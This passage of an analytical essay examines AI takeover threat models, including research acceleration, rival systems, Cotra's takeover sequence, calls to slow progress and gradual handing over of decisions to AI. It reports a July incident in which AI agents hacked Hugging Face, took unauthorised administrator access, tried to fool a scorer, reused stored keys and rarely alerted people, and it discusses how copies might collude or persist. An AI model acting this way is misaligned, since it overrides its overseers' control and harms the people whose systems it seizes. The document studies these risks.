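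In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, distinguish a system's capability, which is what it can do, from its power, which is its ability to change the world around it. People today are far more powerful than people were 10,000 years ago, with much the same brains, because they have better tools and institutions. AI is another such tool, and defenders have it too. A very capable system has little power until somebody gives it access to money, machines and authority, so Narayanan and Kapoor want policy to focus on what people let AI systems do. They also expect adoption to take decades, as it did with electricity in factories. Organisations will try a system on small tasks before trusting it with large ones, and a tendency to misread instructions will probably show up in these early trials.

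Their distinction between capability and power explains much of what happened in July. The agents could find unknown flaws in software, but they had no money or factories and couldn't stop OpenAI from ending their runs. Still, they took administrator access to Hugging Face's servers that nobody had given them, so in computer systems capability can turn into power without anyone's consent. Their account of slow adoption still fits hospitals and power grids, but programmers have adopted agents within months, and many let the agents run without asking permission.

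### Rival AI systems

Several companies and at least two great powers are building advanced AI, so a system that tried to take over would probably face others that opposed it. Karnofsky thinks this balance of power is a reasonable objection to many stories about dangerous technology. But he says the balance doesn't help if the AI systems have a common interest opposed to people's and are willing to coordinate, because the outcome then depends only on how AI's total numbers and resources compare with humanity's.

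This reply assumes what is in dispute. Two systems with different aims might each gain by joining forces against people, but either could also gain by reporting the other, since people would have good reason to reward it. Copies of a single model are more likely to stay allied. In July almost none of OpenAI's agents considered alerting a person, though the two models involved came from the same developer. When Hugging Face investigated, agents running GLM-5.2, another developer's model, did the analysis for the defenders in hours. One case of each kind is weak evidence, but it suggests that this danger is smaller with several independent developers than when every company runs the same model.

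The scenario AI 2027 has a single company dominating the American AI race, while *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) explores a world with rival systems. One commenter on the latter suggests that companies would lose control of their resources to an AI when it has enough military power on its side to stop anyone from taking those resources back. No AI system is anywhere near control by this test.

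Rivalry between governments could add to the danger. A government that feared sabotage or theft would protect its data centres with guards and independent power supplies, which would also make any AI system inside unusually hard to switch off.

### Copies that build better models

The copies might not stay ordinary, because AI research is work that agents can do on computers. Copies of a PhD-level model can suggest changes to a training method, write the code, run small experiments and study the results. If some of the changes work, the developer trains a better model, and copies of that model continue the research.

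Whether this loop speeds up depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose each advance doubles how much research the copies can do in a month. If the next advance takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, it arrives in three quarters of the time, and the one after that arrives sooner still. If it takes three times as much work, it takes one and a half times as long, and progress slows even though the copies keep improving.

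The best evidence on the speed of this loop comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic with access to unpublished results and staff, and reported on 5 November 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's main finding was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, which would mean AI was adding roughly 0.8 years of progress to each year.

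These numbers are uncertain. The index behind them measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic could also censor the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said the details could show other companies how to go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Even so, the direction surprised people who had studied the question. Zvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and quotes Cotra's reading that Anthropic has already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety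 policy.

Anthropic's employees report a much larger effect. In informal polls, those using the best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express. METR treats this as very weak evidence. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its sample size and question framing, and had pointed to its own earlier research showing how badly people judge AI's effect on their productivity.

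The gap between 12 and 2 still bears on the dispute about computing power. AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, which takes chips and time however fast they think. Suppose the staff are right that AI speeds up the thinking part of research 12-fold but research as a whole only twofold. By Amdahl's law, thinking was about 55% of the work before the speedup, and even infinitely fast researchers would raise the pace to only 2.2 times. If the real overall gain is threefold, thinking was about 73% of the work and the ceiling is higher, at about 3.7 times.

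People who expect a bigger acceleration reply that fast researchers can choose better experiments and learn more from small ones, which raises the ceiling. Christiano concedes that machine learning is messier than mathematics and more limited by computing power, but he points out that it also gets far more money and attention. METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, although its view changed several times during the study and it has no confidence in that conclusion. Zvi adds that Anthropic removed the analysis of possible obstacles from the published report, so outsiders can't judge it.

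METR found that computing didn't cause the *acceleration*, but Anthropic's supply of chips kept growing throughout. Nobody has shown how fast AI researchers could advance on a fixed supply. Copies that had escaped their developer would have a fixed supply at best.

If this loop runs quickly, ordinary copies matter mainly because they build more capable successors, which would then carry out any takeover. This is the more plausible route to lasting control, but it depends on a claim about research that doesn't follow from speed and copying alone.

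### From a hidden deployment to wider control

In a 2022 essay, *Without Specific Countermeasures, the Easiest Path to Transformative AI Likely Leads to AI Takeover*, Cotra described how this might happen at a single company. The company trains one model on many kinds of tasks and rewards it based on people's ratings. The model learns a lot about the company and about how its own training works. The company then runs many copies to speed up its research, until the work goes faster than its staff can follow. The copies could then get more reward by seizing control of the ratings than by pleasing the people who give them. Cotra assumes that the company is racing its competitors and takes only obvious, cheap precautions, so the warning is about a particular way of building AI.

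Each stage now has some evidence, but its strength varies widely. METR's finding on rogue deployments suggests that agents could start acting undetected inside a company. Hundreds of agents tried to fool a scorer in the Hugging Face attack, and some of OpenAI's agents went on to gain full control of a research cluster. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Inside the OpenAI agent swarm that hacked Hugging Face*, Cotra discusses what the incident means for training smarter AIs that may help improve AI itself. No evidence yet shows agents keeping control of a company's systems against people who know about the agents, or extending that control beyond the company.

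Persistence used to be the weak point in the sequence, because agents with short tasks have little use for long plans. Redwood Research argued in August 2026 that agents with short-term aims could still make a later takeover easier. They might leave behind a weakened security system or lasting access to the company's systems, or pass on ideas that spread to later models. OpenAI's agents had already done something similar on a small scale when they used keys that earlier agents had stored. The later agents didn't need a long-term plan because the stored keys already gave them access.

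*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* offers a useful way to judge chains like this one. A failure has to spread, people's attempts to stop it have to fail, and recovery has to become impossible. Each step needs its own argument, and evidence for one doesn't support the others. In Cotra's sequence, the events of July are strong evidence for the early steps and almost none for the last.

### The case for slowing down, and the doubters

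In his second lecture, Christiano says he expects AI to have advantages over people in hacking, politics and persuasion, using drones and robots, and developing new weapons. He says the pace of progress can't continue forever, but there is "really no evidence" it will slow within four years. If progress continues as it has since 2018, in four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything and think far faster. He thinks the many mathematical results from October outdid those of the previous decade, and he calls them an extremely alarming warning because the same thing could happen in machine learning.

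In a November 2026 podcast, Paul Christiano put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about a third if developers don't slow down, and the risk of losing control in that year nearer to 10% than 1%. Zvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) quotes him saying that this rests largely on AI's recent performance in mathematics and computer science and on the recent METR report on Anthropic. He also worries that a pause might fail because someone would steal the paused model, leaving its developer in a close race with a less careful rival.

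His forecast depends on systems far better than people, so it lends little support to the idea that PhD-level copies could take over, though it does support the worry that they wouldn't stay PhD-level for long. Zvi, who largely shares Christiano's alarm, says many readers will reject the claim that an incident like July's with a much stronger model could escalate until nobody could undo it. He lists several ways it might stop short of that: the system could get its reward and stop seeking further control, it could decline to take the risk, or people could notice while the damage was still reversible.

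In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the head of a leading developer called on 12 September for slower AI progress (Amodei, 2026). One reason he gives for changing his mind is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it now helps to build its successors. The other is the Hugging Face attack. He thinks a swarm with the same faults and greater abilities could, within 6 to 12 months, take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

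Such a botnet would be a disaster, and if people couldn't remove it, it might count as a lasting loss of control over part of the world's computers. That would still be much less than control over governments or armies, and Amodei presents the botnet as a stage on the way to worse outcomes.

He proposes three steps:

- Each leading developer gives outside evaluators continuing access, much like that of an employee. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, and according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026) it plans to give them desks, badges and laptops.
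- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. This may need a government waiver from competition law.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, and to find ways of checking that everybody keeps to it.

Amodei wants time to make models safe before they reach critical abilities, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He doesn't want to halt training, though. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the danger from them.

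The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with it. Anthropic has taken only one step alone, admitting evaluators, which doesn't slow anything down by itself. METR found the company moving at about double its old pace in the weeks around the essay. This doesn't make Amodei's reasons wrong, but it shows that one company's concern does little to slow it down while its rivals keep going.

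Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, wants a pause too, but for different reasons. Shapira, in *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*, introduces him as relatively unworried about a rogue superintelligence that wipes people out. They disagree about, among other things, whether the ceiling on intelligence is as high as the alarming forecasts require. Casper fears that a handful of companies will control extremely powerful AI and leave the public enfeebled. He even opposes research on making superintelligent systems obey their creators, because he distrusts those creators. He thinks the most likely future is gradual disempowerment, in which people give control away without any machine having to seize it.

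### Handing decisions over

People could lose control passively, even without hostile copies or a plan, if AI systems make decisions faster and at lower cost than people and are right often enough. Premises 1 to 3 nearly establish these conditions.

Suppose a bank uses agents to assess loans. At first, an employee reads the agent's advice and makes each decision. The advice is usually good and the queue is long, so employees begin to approve it without much thought, much as programmers approve their agents' commands. The bank then has employees check only disputed cases, so it needs fewer employees. Some years later, the staff who knew how to judge a loan have left, the bank handles more loans than any human team could, and the rules exist mainly inside a model. The directors can still switch the model off, but they would have to stop lending.

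Jones (2026), in a lecture at Gresham College, uses the driving licence to describe this change. A licence certifies that a person has the skill and judgement to stay in control of a car. As cars start driving themselves, people turn from drivers into supervisors and then into passengers, and the licence means less and less. Jones sees the danger in people becoming less attentive and less skilled, rather than in the machine becoming more capable.

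Competition pushes organisations to hand decisions to AI, even if none of them thinks this is wise. A bank that keeps human decision-makers pays more and answers its customers more slowly, so it loses business to one that doesn't. Christiano makes the same point about countries, which run a risk by not using AI when others do.

It is much less clear that the loss of control would last. People depend completely on electricity but still control it, because they decide who supplies it and on what terms. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes the further steps that a lasting loss would require: AI systems take over important decisions, people's real influence shrinks, and people then lose every realistic means of getting it back. Delegation doesn't cause the last step as long as people keep the right to decide, a person or system that could replace the AI, and institutions able to change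 the arrangement.

Unlike electricity, AI can take over the work of checking and replacing AI. If agents assess a bank's loans, audit those assessments, advise the regulator and help choose next year's model, the people meant to revise the arrangement learn about it only from the systems they might want to replace. Competition doesn't require an organisation to go that far, because keeping a small staff who can still do the work by hand costs much less than having humans make every decision. But that staff brings in no revenue in an ordinary year, so its budget is easy to cut.

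The passive route would also make an active one easier. The AI copies in Karnofsky's argument need money, hardware and control of machines before they can threaten anyone, and he expects people to provide most of this because it is profitable. Many objections to his argument rest on what AI systems lack in 2026. They have no factories, command no armies, and run in buildings whose owners could do without them for a week. Each of these becomes less true as people hand more work to AI systems, even if the models never improve.
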